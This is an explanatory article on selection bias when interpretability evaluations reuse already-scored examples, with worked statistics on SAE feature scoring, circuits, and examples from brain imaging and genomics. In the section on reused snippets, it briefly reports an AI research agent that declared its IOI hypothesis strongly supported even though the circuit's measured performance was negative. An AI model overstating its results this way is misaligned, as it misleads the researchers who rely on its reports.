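# Reusing already-scored examples to evaluate interpretability methods: selection effects and how to avoid them

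## How interpretability methods are scored and how examples come to be reused

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe one common approach as reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test each hypothesis on examples, which may be snippets of text, prompts, or components of the model itself.

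Often some of these are scored examples, meaning that an earlier study, or an earlier stage of the same study, has already recorded a result on them. Chance errors in that result can carry over into the new measurement. A fresh example comes from the same source, but no earlier step of the work has scored it, inspected it or selected on it. How much the difference matters depends on how the scores are produced.

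### One feature, from raw text to a score

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to represent those activations using a few active features at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person could name. For example, the research group EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Features come without labels, and an SAE can have millions of them, so researchers use language models to label them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the neurons of GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). One language model, the explainer, describes a neuron or feature from examples. A scorer, which may be the same model or another, tests the description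 on other examples.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version that much later work copies. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they show the explainer 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it fires, with the firing tokens marked, and the explainer writes a short description. To compare design choices, they then test each description on 200 other texts. The feature fires on 100 of them, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strength, and does not fire on the other 100.

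There are several ways to run the test. In simulation, the scorer reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the true activations a, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out as OpenAI's code computes it, over the tokens of all the texts pooled together:

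r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with Llama 3.1 70B as scorer and 100 texts per feature, scoring 100,000 features costs $3,600 with the cheaper of the two simulation variants, $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing.

Detection shows the scorer a whole text without marks and asks whether the feature fires anywhere in it. Fuzzing marks some tokens and asks whether the marked tokens fit the description. Both produce yes-or-no answers, which Chen grades by balanced accuracy:

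BA = ½ × (share of active texts answered "yes" + share of inactive texts answered "no")

A scorer that answers "yes" to everything gets 0.5. In EleutherAI's example, the description "the word stop" is too broad because it matches every active text but also some inactive ones. "Stop after don't" is too narrow and misses the "won't" cases. The tests also measure different things, so a description that names the right token but ignores its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of the same descriptions and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

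Papers usually report an average over many features. The evaluation suite in *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) samples 1,000 features and scores each on only 14 texts. Chanin (2026), who calls the suite the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on one widely used SAE with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across runs. Scores for individual features are less stable than this average. If a feature's true accuracy is 0.84 and the 14 answers are independent, its score has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Two features that score 0.95 and 0.75 may well be equally good, so anyone who picks individual features by these scores is relying partly on luck.

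### Probes and circuits

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person in a biography, and trains a simple classifier to detect it in the model's activations. The probe is graded like any other classifier. Karvonen and colleagues draw 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples for each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, fit the probe on the training examples and report its accuracy on the test examples. To grade an SAE this way, they let the probe read only a few of the SAE's features, so a high score means that those features are enough to detect the concept.

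A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out one task. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some grades for circuits are numerical. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which describes an automated checker for the work of AI research agents, reports a circuit's task performance and a correlation of logits, the model's raw output scores. For one circuit that predicts acronyms, the logit correlation was 0.66 in the agent's original run and 0.72 in the checker's replication.

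Other scores come from comparing one written description with another. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent describe each component of the circuits in six published analyses, then asked GPT-5, as judge, to match each description to one written by human experts. The examples in this evaluation are the components as well as the prompts, and each circuit has few components. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, for instance, has 18 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens.

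### What a held-out set promises

A held-out set consists of examples that played no part in any decision about the method. The average score on such a set is an unbiased estimate of how the method would do on new examples from the same source, and the only error is chance. For a true accuracy p and n independent examples, this error has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.06 when p is 0.8 and n is 40. Once somebody has used the examples to make a decision about the method, the formula no longer accounts for all of the error, and the remainder tends to make the method look better than it is.

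Interpretability papers often use "held out" in a weaker sense. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) measure a feature's activation on 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens and take the 20 with the highest activation. GPT-4 writes a description of the feature from five of the 20, and the description is scored on another five highly activating fragments plus five random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise uses two disjoint sets per feature, with 15 contexts for writing the description and 14 for scoring it. Both sets come from a slice of web text that the paper calls held out, presumably meaning that it wasn't used to train the SAE.

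These studies meet the minimum requirement of giving the explainer and the scorer separate texts, but the scoring texts could still have been used in other decisions.

### How 1,000 snippets get used up

In an invented example, a researcher downloads 1,000 snippets, and the "stop" feature fires on 70 of them. A real SAE feature would fire far less often, but the higher rate keeps the numbers small. She shows the explainer the 20 snippets with the strongest activations, then runs detection on 20 of the other active snippets and 20 inactive ones. The scorer answers "yes" on 17 of the active snippets and "no" on 15 of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

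Six months later, a colleague wants to check the old description with a better scorer. He has the file of 70 active snippets but no record of which ones the explainer saw, so he draws 35 at random. On average, ten of them were in the explainer's prompt. The explainer wrote its description to fit those ten, so they will tend to raise the score. A probe's test score tends to rise for the same reason when a training sentence is included in its test set.

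Before the researcher reported her own score of 0.80, she tried five prompts for the explainer, scored each on the same 40 snippets and kept the best. She calls the snippets held out in good faith, because the explainer never saw them, but she used them to choose the prompt. Researchers can choose a layer or activation threshold in the same way. Paulo and colleagues list tuning pipeline settings as one purpose of scoring, and Karvonen and colleagues compared two ways of pooling activations for their probes and kept the slightly more accurate one. This kind of tuning is fine unless the same examples are also used to compute the final score.

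Next she reads the scorer's eight mistakes. Two snippets are garbled and the others look ambiguous, so she deletes all eight and saves the remaining 32 as a "clean" set. The scorer's recorded answers are right on all 32. If she ran the scorer again, some answers would change, and every change would be from right to wrong. This is regression to the mean: cases chosen for an extreme noisy score tend to land closer to average when measured again. If she had instead saved the eight mistakes as a "hard" set, the next scorer would have looked like an improvement even if it was no better.

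Finally she puts everything online. Real projects do this on a large scale. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and the public site Neuronpedia stores scored runs with their texts, activations and verdicts. Chen analysed 1,001 of these runs for 500 randomly drawn features. A language model later trained on web data may learn from such results, and a laboratory that has never used the 1,000 snippets may then use that model as its explainer.

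Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, could list the components of the IOI circuit, down to layer and head numbers, without running any experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recall. During the analysis, Claude's output gave no hint that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published vocabulary. Memory probably does not fully explain the agent's accuracy. When the researchers blended the experimental results with scrambled ones, accuracy dropped sharply once the scrambled share passed 70 per cent, which should not happen if the agent were only reciting. Below that share, accuracy barely moved, and the researchers could not tell whether memory or the remaining signal sustained it. *The Story is Not the Science* raises a similar suspicion about an agent that declared its IOI hypothesis strongly supported although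 the circuit's measured performance was −4.2 per cent.

Before the colleague arrived, the explainer and the scorer had used 60 of the 1,000 snippets, and the feature fires on only 30 of the remaining 940. Active examples run out first, and in real data they run out quickly. A full run in the style of Paulo and colleagues uses 140 active texts per feature, 40 to describe it and 100 to score it, so a second scoring on fresh texts would bring the total to 240. In one SAE with 131,000 features, they found that about 30 per cent of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times in the whole 10 million tokens. A second clean run for those features needs new text, which makes it tempting to reuse the old.

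Strictly speaking, none of the 1,000 snippets is fresh, because the researcher had to record the feature's activation on every one of them to find the 70. But an activation is an exact computation that gives the same result each time, so choosing the 20 strongest snippets makes them unrepresentative without inflating their activations by chance. The scorer's verdicts are noisy, so choosing snippets by their verdicts makes them unrepresentative and also favors those that scored well by chance.

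### Choosing snippets and choosing features

One published benchmark openly selects its examples. For the RAVEL test, which checks whether an intervention can change one fact about an entity without changing its other facts, Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the language model predicts most accurately. This is sensible because a fact the model gets wrong is a poor test of where it stores facts. But the result then describes well-known entities, and readers should not extend it to obscure ones.

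Researchers also select features and methods. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, point out that steering a model, analysing a circuit and inspecting features by hand often depend on picking particular features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, trained a text-embedding model using about 300 features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. They took these features from a network they did not otherwise study, to lower the risk that the embedding model would overfit to texts it had already seen. Chanin describes how researchers compare slightly different SAE designs on noisy scores and build further work on whichever variant scores best.

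Both kinds of selection make results biased, but they need different fixes. If a researcher picks a feature because it scored 0.95 on 14 texts, scoring it on 14 new texts gives an unbiased estimate for that feature. But the new texts don't make the feature typical of its SAE, and averaging over a hundred features picked this way still gives little information about the thousands that weren't picked.

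### Four views on reuse

One view is that researchers should measure only on examples that no earlier step has used. Another is that they can reuse an example if they score it again independently or correct the old score for the way the example was chosen. A more relaxed view is that reuse is mostly harmless because the distortion is small compared with the other errors in these scores. The most demanding view is that excluding used examples is not enough, since fresh ones help little when the test items are badly built or the model under test has already learned the published answer.

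Most of the statistics behind these views comes from other fields, including psychology, medicine and brain imaging. The formulas were developed for noisy measurements of people, so they apply to sparse autoencoders only where a feature's score behaves like those measurements.

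## How choosing examples by a noisy score biases the next measurement

Those formulas start from a simple model of a score:

observed score = lasting value + noise

An example's score is the sum of a lasting value and noise. The lasting value is the average score the example would get if researchers could score it endlessly under the same conditions. The noise is the difference between any one score and that average. It averages zero in the long run and does not depend on the lasting value. Psychologists have long used this model for test scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies it to language models, writing a model's score on a question as a mean for that question plus a random component.

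Because the two parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability, written R below, is the lasting part's share:

R = variance of lasting values / variance of observed scores

A single yes-or-no verdict can have low reliability (R). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how often language models get the same question right when they answer it repeatedly. Across questions, a model's chance of success roughly followed a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) has a mean of α/(α + β) and narrows around it as α and β grow. If the chance of success follows Beta(α, β), a single answer has an R of 1/(α + β + 1). Wang found that Beta(p, 1 − p) fits well, where p is the model's overall accuracy, so R is 0.5 at any accuracy. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so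 a scorer's verdicts on feature descriptions could be more or less reliable than this.

What counts as noise depends on what changes between scorings. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). At 0.8, most of the noise came from models changing their answers to the same question, and at 0.2, most came from differences between questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the variance of a score into nine terms, including the item, the prompt wording and their interaction. If one wording of the scorer's prompt happens to raise a snippet's score, rerunning the same prompt will raise it again, and this chance effect will look like a stable property of the snippet. A scorer run with a fixed random seed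 should give the same answer every time, so its reliability would look perfect and reruns would not reveal the chance effects of that seed and prompt.

### What one score is worth

Suppose a pool of examples has an average score of μ, and one example scored x. If lasting values and noise both follow normal distributions, the best guess at the example's lasting value is

expected lasting value = μ + R × (x − μ)

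The multiplier is the slope of the line that best predicts lasting values from scores. This slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. Because noise is independent of the lasting value, the covariance equals the variance of the lasting values, so the slope is R. If R is 0.5, an example that scored 0.20 above average probably has a lasting value about 0.10 above average. The estimate is lower than the score because there are more moderately good examples that could get that score with good luck than very good ones that could get it with ordinary luck.

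A new, independent score has the same expected value, because its noise averages zero. R is therefore also the correlation between two independent scorings of the same pool, so researchers can estimate it by scoring the pool twice. Health researchers use the same rule. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of methods for observational studies, collects several versions that shrink a patient's first reading toward the population mean by an amount that depends on the correlation between first and later readings.

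Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, shows how large regression to the mean can be without any intervention. He followed health-plan members with any of three chronic illnesses for two years when no programme for those illnesses was running. The most expensive fifth cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 in the first year, depending on the illness, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The cheapest fifth cost less than $300 in the first year and $4,700 to $8,000 in the second. A programme that had enrolled the expensive members at the end of the first year would have appeared to save a lot of money, even if it had no effect.

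### Keeping the top tenth

The same arithmetic applies when a researcher picks features. Suppose she scores each SAE feature in a large pool by the share of detection answers that were right across 48 texts. The scores have a mean of 0.60, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.5. Half the variance is therefore noise, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.071, about what 48 independent yes-or-no answers would produce at an accuracy of 0.60.

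She keeps the top 10 per cent, which means every feature that scored above about 0.728. In a normal distribution, the top tenth lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. (The figure is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the share of cases beyond it.) Her chosen features therefore have an average old score of

0.60 + 1.755 × 0.10 ≈ 0.776

When she scores them again on 48 new texts each, the formula predicts an average of

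0.60 + 0.5 × 1.755 × 0.10 ≈ 0.688

Linden gave both expressions in general form and checked them by simulation. He drew 10,000 pairs of first-year and second-year costs from a normal distribution and repeated this 10,000 times. With a correlation of 0.5, costs in the top fifth fell by $945.21 on average, and the formula gave $945.10.

The researcher's old scores for the chosen features are inflated by 0.088 because she picked them partly when noise happened to raise their scores. A fresh measurement removes this error, but the new average of 0.688 is still 0.088 above the pool's average because the chosen features really are better than the pool. If she reports 0.688 as the typical score of a feature in this SAE, she overstates it by 0.088.

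The two errors are the same size only because R is 0.5. With the mean, the standard deviation and the cutoff unchanged, other reliabilities divide the same total differently:

| Reliability | Average old score | Average when scored again | Inflation of old scores | Distance above the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.776 | 0.644 | 0.132 | 0.044 |
| 0.50 | 0.776 | 0.688 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 0.75 | 0.776 | 0.732 | 0.044 | 0.132 |
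| 0.90 | 0.776 | 0.758 | 0.018 | 0.158 |

More reliable scores reduce the inflation in the chosen group's old scores, but they also make the group less typical of the pool. Suppose the researcher scores every feature on four separate sets of 48 texts and ranks the features by their average score. These averages have a reliability of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.079. The top tenth averages 0.739 on the scores used to choose it and 0.711 on new ones, so inflation falls from 0.088 to 0.028. The group's distance above the pool on new scores rises from 0.088 to 0.111 because the ranking identifies good features more accurately.

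The bias reverses for low-scoring features. The bottom tenth averages about 0.424 on the old scores and 0.512 on new ones, so a new scorer tested on a "hard" set of these features would show a false gain of 0.088.

The inflation matters if the researcher plans to steer a model with the chosen features, and the distance above the pool average matters if she wants to describe the whole SAE. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) draws a related distinction for A/B tests, in which a company tries several versions of something and adopts the one with the best result. It compares the winner's measured result with the winner's own true mean, and also with the true mean of the version that is truly best, whereas the researcher's second comparison is with the pool average. In the paper's simulations, no correction worked best for every purpose.

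Picking a single winner inflates its score in the same way, and the effect is strongest when the candidates are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a result of this kind, in which the bias vanishes when one candidate is far ahead. The researcher who tried five explainer prompts on the same 40 snippets and kept the best one risked this bias. The best of five independent normal scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and an accuracy of 0.80 on 40 answers has a standard deviation of 0.063. If the five prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would be about 0.07 too high on average. The real figure would probably be lower, because the prompts were scored on the same snippets and their errors were therefore partly shared.

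All this assumes normal distributions, and the normal formula can be well off when scores are skewed. Linden tried it on 118 people who had answered a health survey twice, three months apart, without any treatment in between. For the 34 with the lowest scores it predicted a rise of 3.38 points, and the actual rise was 8.28. SAE scores that average 0.84 and cannot exceed 1 are unlikely to be normal either. The paper on random walks also gives a more general rule, known as Tweedie's formula, which requires normal noise but allows lasting values of any shape:

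expected lasting value = x + (noise variance) × (slope of log f at x)

Here f is the distribution of observed scores in the whole pool. Where higher scores are rarer, the slope is negative and the best guess falls below x. When f is normal, the rule reduces to μ + R × (x − μ).

### Two equally good methods on one set of failures

Selection can also determine which of two methods appears better. Suppose A and B are two ways of describing features, and each either succeeds or fails on an example. Every example has one probability of success under A and one under B. Across the population, both probabilities follow Beta(2, 2), so each method succeeds half the time. A researcher runs A once on a large collection and keeps the examples where A failed as a test of whether B does better.

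Using A's recorded results would be the worst mistake, because A's score on this set is zero by construction, so she runs A again. A failure makes it more likely that an example is hard for A. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of A's success probabilities on the saved examples changes from Beta(2, 2) to Beta(2, 3). The new distribution has a mean of 2/5, so A scores 0.40 on the rerun, compared with 0.50 in the population.

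B's score depends on how far the two methods find the same examples hard. Let c be the correlation between their success probabilities across the population. The variance of Beta(2, 2) is 0.05, and B's expected score on A's failures is

(0.25 − 0.05c) / 0.50 = 0.50 − 0.10c

If exactly the same examples are hard for both methods, c is 1 and both methods score 0.40. If the examples' difficulty for one method is unrelated to their difficulty for the other, c is 0 and B scores 0.50. At a correlation of 0.5, B scores 0.45 and A scores 0.40, even though the methods are equally good and both scores are newly measured.

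An example can end up in the failure set because A scored low by chance, because the example is hard for both methods, or because it is hard for A in particular. Rerunning A removes the effect of chance, and shared difficulty lowers both scores equally. But the set still overrepresents A's particular weaknesses and not B's, because it was selected using only A's failures. On the examples that A passed the first time, the result is reversed, with A scoring 0.60 on a rerun and B scoring 0.55. Over the whole collection they tie at 0.50. If the researcher had saved B's failures instead, A would have scored higher by the same margin.

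For any two methods with the same average success rate m and the same spread of success probabilities, B's lead on A's failures is

m × R × (1 − c)

where R is the reliability of a single verdict. In the example R is 0.2, because Beta(2, 2) is fairly tightly bunched. At the reliability of 0.5 implied by Wang's fit, the lead at c = 0.5 would be 0.125 instead of 0.05. A more reliable verdict is better at picking out the examples that really are hard for A, so it increases B's advantage. A larger test set doesn't help either. With 1,000 saved examples the standard error of the difference is about 0.022, and a lead of 0.05 passes the usual test of significance.

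The unfair lead shrinks as the methods become more alike. Wang found that language models with similar overall accuracy tend to do similarly on individual questions too, so for two such models c may well be high and the lead small. For two interpretability methods that work in different ways, such as a probe and a written description, c could be much lower.

*Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes the same problem in psychology. To show that people can learn without awareness, researchers have tested participants on both awareness and performance, selected those who scored at or below chance on awareness, and found that this group still performed above chance. Shanks simulated 200 participants whose two scores had a correlation of 0.28. The quarter with the lowest awareness scores averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on awareness but only 0.34 below it on performance. Selecting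 low scorers favours participants whose scores underestimated their awareness, so measurement errors don't cancel out within the selected group as they do in the full sample, although researchers who use this approach assume they do.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested something close to the contest between A and B on 18 language models. They used one model at a time as an adversary to make four existing test sets harder. An algorithm repeatedly trained simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations and removed the examples these classifiers usually got right. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining examples. When a model was tested on a set filtered with its own pretrained version, it nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and it never rose. Only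 the weakest models kept their place, because they were already at the bottom.

Phang and colleagues ranked copies that were trained separately from the ones they used for filtering, so bad luck in one training run is unlikely to explain the drop. They point out that filtering with strong models makes rankings noisy, because most models then score close together on the remaining examples. But noise alone should have moved some of the models up.

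### Matching a new set to an old one

A test set built to replace a used-up one can come out too hard, even when every example is new and the builders aimed for equal difficulty. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed this for ImageNet-v2, a newer version of a well-known test set for image recognition. ImageNet-v2's makers had asked about ten people per image whether the picture matched its label, and used the share who said yes to match new images to the original ones.

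Engstrom and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this procedure. Each image has a true approval rate, the share of all possible annotators who would accept its label. These rates follow Beta(α, β) in the pool of candidates and Beta(α + 1, β) in the original test set, which is the target, so they are somewhat higher in the target. The builder collects n votes on each candidate. If k of them are yes, the builder keeps the image with a probability proportional to the frequency of k yes votes in the target divided by their frequency in the pool. This ratio is proportional to k + α.

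If the builder knew each image's true rate s, she would keep it with a probability proportional to s. An image with true rate s receives ns yes votes on average, so in practice its chance of being kept is proportional to ns + α. The extra α matters most for images with a low s, and it lets in too many of them. Multiplying by the pool's distribution gives the approval rates in the new set:

new set = n/(n + α + β) × target + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × pool

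With ten votes and α = β = 2, the target has a mean of 0.600 and the pool a mean of 0.500. The weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the new set has a mean of

0.714 × 0.600 + 0.286 × 0.500 = 0.571

With five votes per image the mean would be 0.556, and with 40 it would be 0.591. It approaches 0.600 as the number of votes grows, but never reaches it. The weight n/(n + α + β) is also the reliability of an average of n votes in the pool. The builder wanted to raise the mean by 0.100 but raised it by 0.071, which is 0.100 times the reliability. This is the same shrinkage as in the formula for a single score.

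An interpretability group would run into this bias if it replaced a set of snippets with new ones from a harder pool, matching them to the old set on ten scorer verdicts each. Every method would do worse on the new snippets, and the group might conclude that the methods had overfitted to the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of the reported drop in accuracy on ImageNet-v2 to this kind of mismatch, and they had to collect new votes to make that estimate.

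They needed new votes because the old ones could not reveal the error. They explain this with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, because their record matches that of the rigged ones. Out of 10,240 fair coins, about ten will qualify. Together, these ten have 100 heads in 100 flips. A standard error computed from those flips would be zero, and resampling them would produce only heads. If someone flips the ten coins again, about half the flips will come up tails.

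The votes on the matched images have the same defect. In the worked example, the recorded votes on the new set average 0.600, as intended, because the builder used those same votes for the matching. Engstrom and colleagues checked this on the original ImageNet-v2 data by matching with five votes per image and holding back the rest. In one version, the votes used for matching averaged 0.73 and the held-back votes averaged 0.70. In another, the averages were 0.71 and 0.69.

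About half of all the discarded coins' flips were tails. Anyone who knows how the full pile behaved will expect a few fair coins to land heads ten times in a row, and won't conclude that those coins are rigged. The shrinkage formula likewise requires μ, the average of the whole pool, which isn't included in a file that contains only the chosen examples. If a project publishes its selected examples without the scores of the rejected ones, later users can't work out how much the selection inflated the scores.

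### When choosing examples does no harm

Choosing examples causes no bias if the choice is independent of both the noise in the scores and what the scores measure. A random draw meets both conditions. So does taking every tenth snippet in a file, if the order of the file is unrelated to how hard the snippets are.

Other selection rules meet only one of these conditions. Testing on the snippets where a feature fires most strongly gives fair verdicts for those snippets, but the verdicts may not hold for weaker activations, which can be harder to describe. If R is 0, the scores are pure noise, so the top tenth is a random sample of the pool, but its original scores are inflated. Scoring it again gives a correct answer for both the chosen examples and the pool.

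Choosing examples by one test and reporting their scores on another avoids selection bias only if the two tests have independent errors and measure unrelated things. Fuzzing and detection scores for the same description are related, since a good description tends to raise both. Their errors may also be correlated, because the same scorer could misread an ambiguous description in both tests. Features chosen for high fuzzing scores would then have inflated detection scores too.

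It is easier to keep selection from biasing a comparison than an average, because a comparison stays fair as long as selection affects both sides equally. Linden recommends random assignment for this reason. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new explainer prompt helps the features in the bottom tenth, whose scores would rise from 0.424 to 0.512 even without it. She can split those features at random, write new descriptions for one half with the old prompt and the other half with the new one, and score both on new texts. Regression to the mean raises both halves by the same amount, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the prompts. The result applies to features that scored badly the first time, and the new prompt may help the rest more or less.

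## The case for excluding every example already used

Correcting for selection requires numbers that a researcher may not have, and she doesn't need them if she tests on examples that no earlier step has used. To shrink an inflated score, she needs its reliability and the average of the pool it came from. To remove one method's unfair lead over another, she needs to know how much the two methods tend to do poorly on the same examples.

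The reason takes one line of algebra. Let U be the used examples and F the fresh ones. Let m be whatever description, feature or prompt she settled on after looking at U, and let A(m) be its average score over the whole source. If F is a random draw from the source and independent of U, then

expected average score of m on F, given U = A(m)

Once U is fixed, m is fixed too, and the noise in F did not influence her choice. This holds whatever the shape of the noise, however many options she tried and however she chose among them. If some of F is also in U, her choice may depend on the noise in F, and she can't work out the resulting error without a model of that noise.

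Exclusion is also easy to check. A reader can compare two lists of identifiers to see whether they overlap, whereas checking a correction requires judging its assumptions. Exclusion leaves a smaller test set, but the resulting loss of precision shows up in the standard error, unlike bias.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

A functional MRI scan records activity in roughly 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers usually pick a few of them for closer study. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) warned against double dipping, or using the same data both to choose what to analyse and to measure the result.

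Their first demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Within one brain region, they used all the scanning runs to select every voxel whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They split the data only after this selection, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90 per cent accuracy. When they put random numbers through the same steps, they got equivalent results.

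They then chose the voxels using data independent of the test runs. Accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance (50 per cent). On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant. The selection had produced the entire apparent finding about the task and exaggerated a real one about the kind of object.

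The data were split into odd and even runs only after the voxels had been selected on all the runs, so the split did not remove the selection effect. Among many voxels of pure noise, a few will by chance respond to a condition in the same way in both halves of the data, and selecting on all the runs picks out those few. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake if she chooses SAE features or a probe's layer using the full set of examples and splits the examples afterwards.

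A second demonstration showed that strict significance tests do not solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain with a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for the number of tests, and then compared A with B inside it. The true difference was zero, but they found a significant difference at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, where about five would be expected. The procedure had found the right region, but it had also included some voxels at the edges because noise raised their activity in condition A.

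A selection rule that seems neutral can also bias the result. Suppose a researcher chooses voxels by the sum of their average responses to conditions A and B, then tests the difference between the two. If B has fewer measurements, its average is noisier, so the rule favours voxels whose B average is high by chance. Similarly, if she runs one scorer ten times and another once, then picks snippets by their combined score, the selection will favour the scorer she ran once.

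Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise researchers to ask first whether they need to select, since they can often analyse every voxel and correct for the number of tests. If they do select, they should use independent data for the final analysis unless they can show that the selection cannot affect the result. Researchers could also model the effect of the selection, but in 2009 Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no example of this in their field.

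SAE features allow the same approach. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, proposes testing about 10,000 features at once for differences between groups of texts and correcting for the number of tests. A language model describes the features that pass, and the descriptions are then graded on held-out texts. Carlson borrows the word "firewall" for the separation between generating a hypothesis and testing it.

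Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one case of double dipping in 57 of them (42 per cent). Another 20 papers gave too little detail to tell. The affected analysis was sometimes peripheral, and they could not measure the size of the distortion, so they did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, later estimated that more than 3,000 studies in a decade were affected, but used a broader definition that counts analyses presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery.

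Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results". It moves results towards the hypothesis, so authors and reviewers have little reason to look for it.

### Genes chosen before cross-validation

The same problem arose earlier in genomics. Several groups had reported that two or three genes were enough to distinguish tissue types almost without error. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined two of the data sets. One contained 62 colon tissue samples, some from tumours and some normal, with measurements of 2,000 genes. The other contained 72 leukaemia samples of two types, with measurements of 7,129 genes.

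Researchers usually tested a classifier by cross-validation. They divided the samples into parts, trained the classifier on all but one part, tested it on the remaining part, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. But they had already chosen the genes using all the samples. Ambroise and McLachlan chose the genes again in every round, using only the training samples.

| Data | Error with genes chosen on all samples | Error with genes chosen again in each round |
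|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon, diagnoses shuffled | close to 0% | 40–45% |

In the first two rows, the uncorrected figures are for three genes, and the corrected colon figure is for eight or more. For the last row, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the diagnoses at random 20 times, so no gene could carry information about them. With 128 genes chosen using all the samples, the classifier still appeared nearly perfect.

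The large number of genes explains this. With 62 samples and 2,000 unrelated genes, the highest correlation between a gene and the diagnosis will typically exceed 0.4 by chance. Chance correlations are often weaker in interpretability data sets. With 5,000 examples and 16,000 unrelated features, the highest would be only about 0.06. But a researcher choosing among thousands of features with a few dozen labelled prompts faces much the same problem as the geneticists.

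Ambroise and McLachlan thought it impractical to set samples aside permanently when there were so few, so they recommended ten-fold cross-validation with the gene selection repeated in each round. This still follows the principle of exclusion, because each classifier is tested only on samples that weren't used to build it. But it works only if a computer can repeat the selection procedure from the start. A researcher who has changed her prompt after reading the scorer's mistakes can't repeat that decision as if she had never read them.

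### The overlap in delphi

EleutherAI's open-source interpretability tool delphi, which implements the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, randomly draws one set of texts for the explainer and another for the test. Chen found that delphi resets the random number generator to the same seed for both draws, so both use the same sequence of random numbers. As a result, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

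Chen discovered this overlap while rebuilding the sampler for a paper about a different problem, in which several public pipelines, including delphi, build test items in a way that gives away the answer. The paper, including its appendices, does not measure how the overlap affects scores.

Assume that all 50 test examples are active texts, that the explainer saw ten of them, and that the scorer accepts 80 per cent of the other 40. If the scorer accepted all ten texts the explainer saw, the overall share accepted would rise from 0.80 to 0.84 and balanced accuracy would rise by 0.02. These are the largest possible increases. The true effect is probably smaller, since a good description should fit new texts almost as well as the ones it came from.

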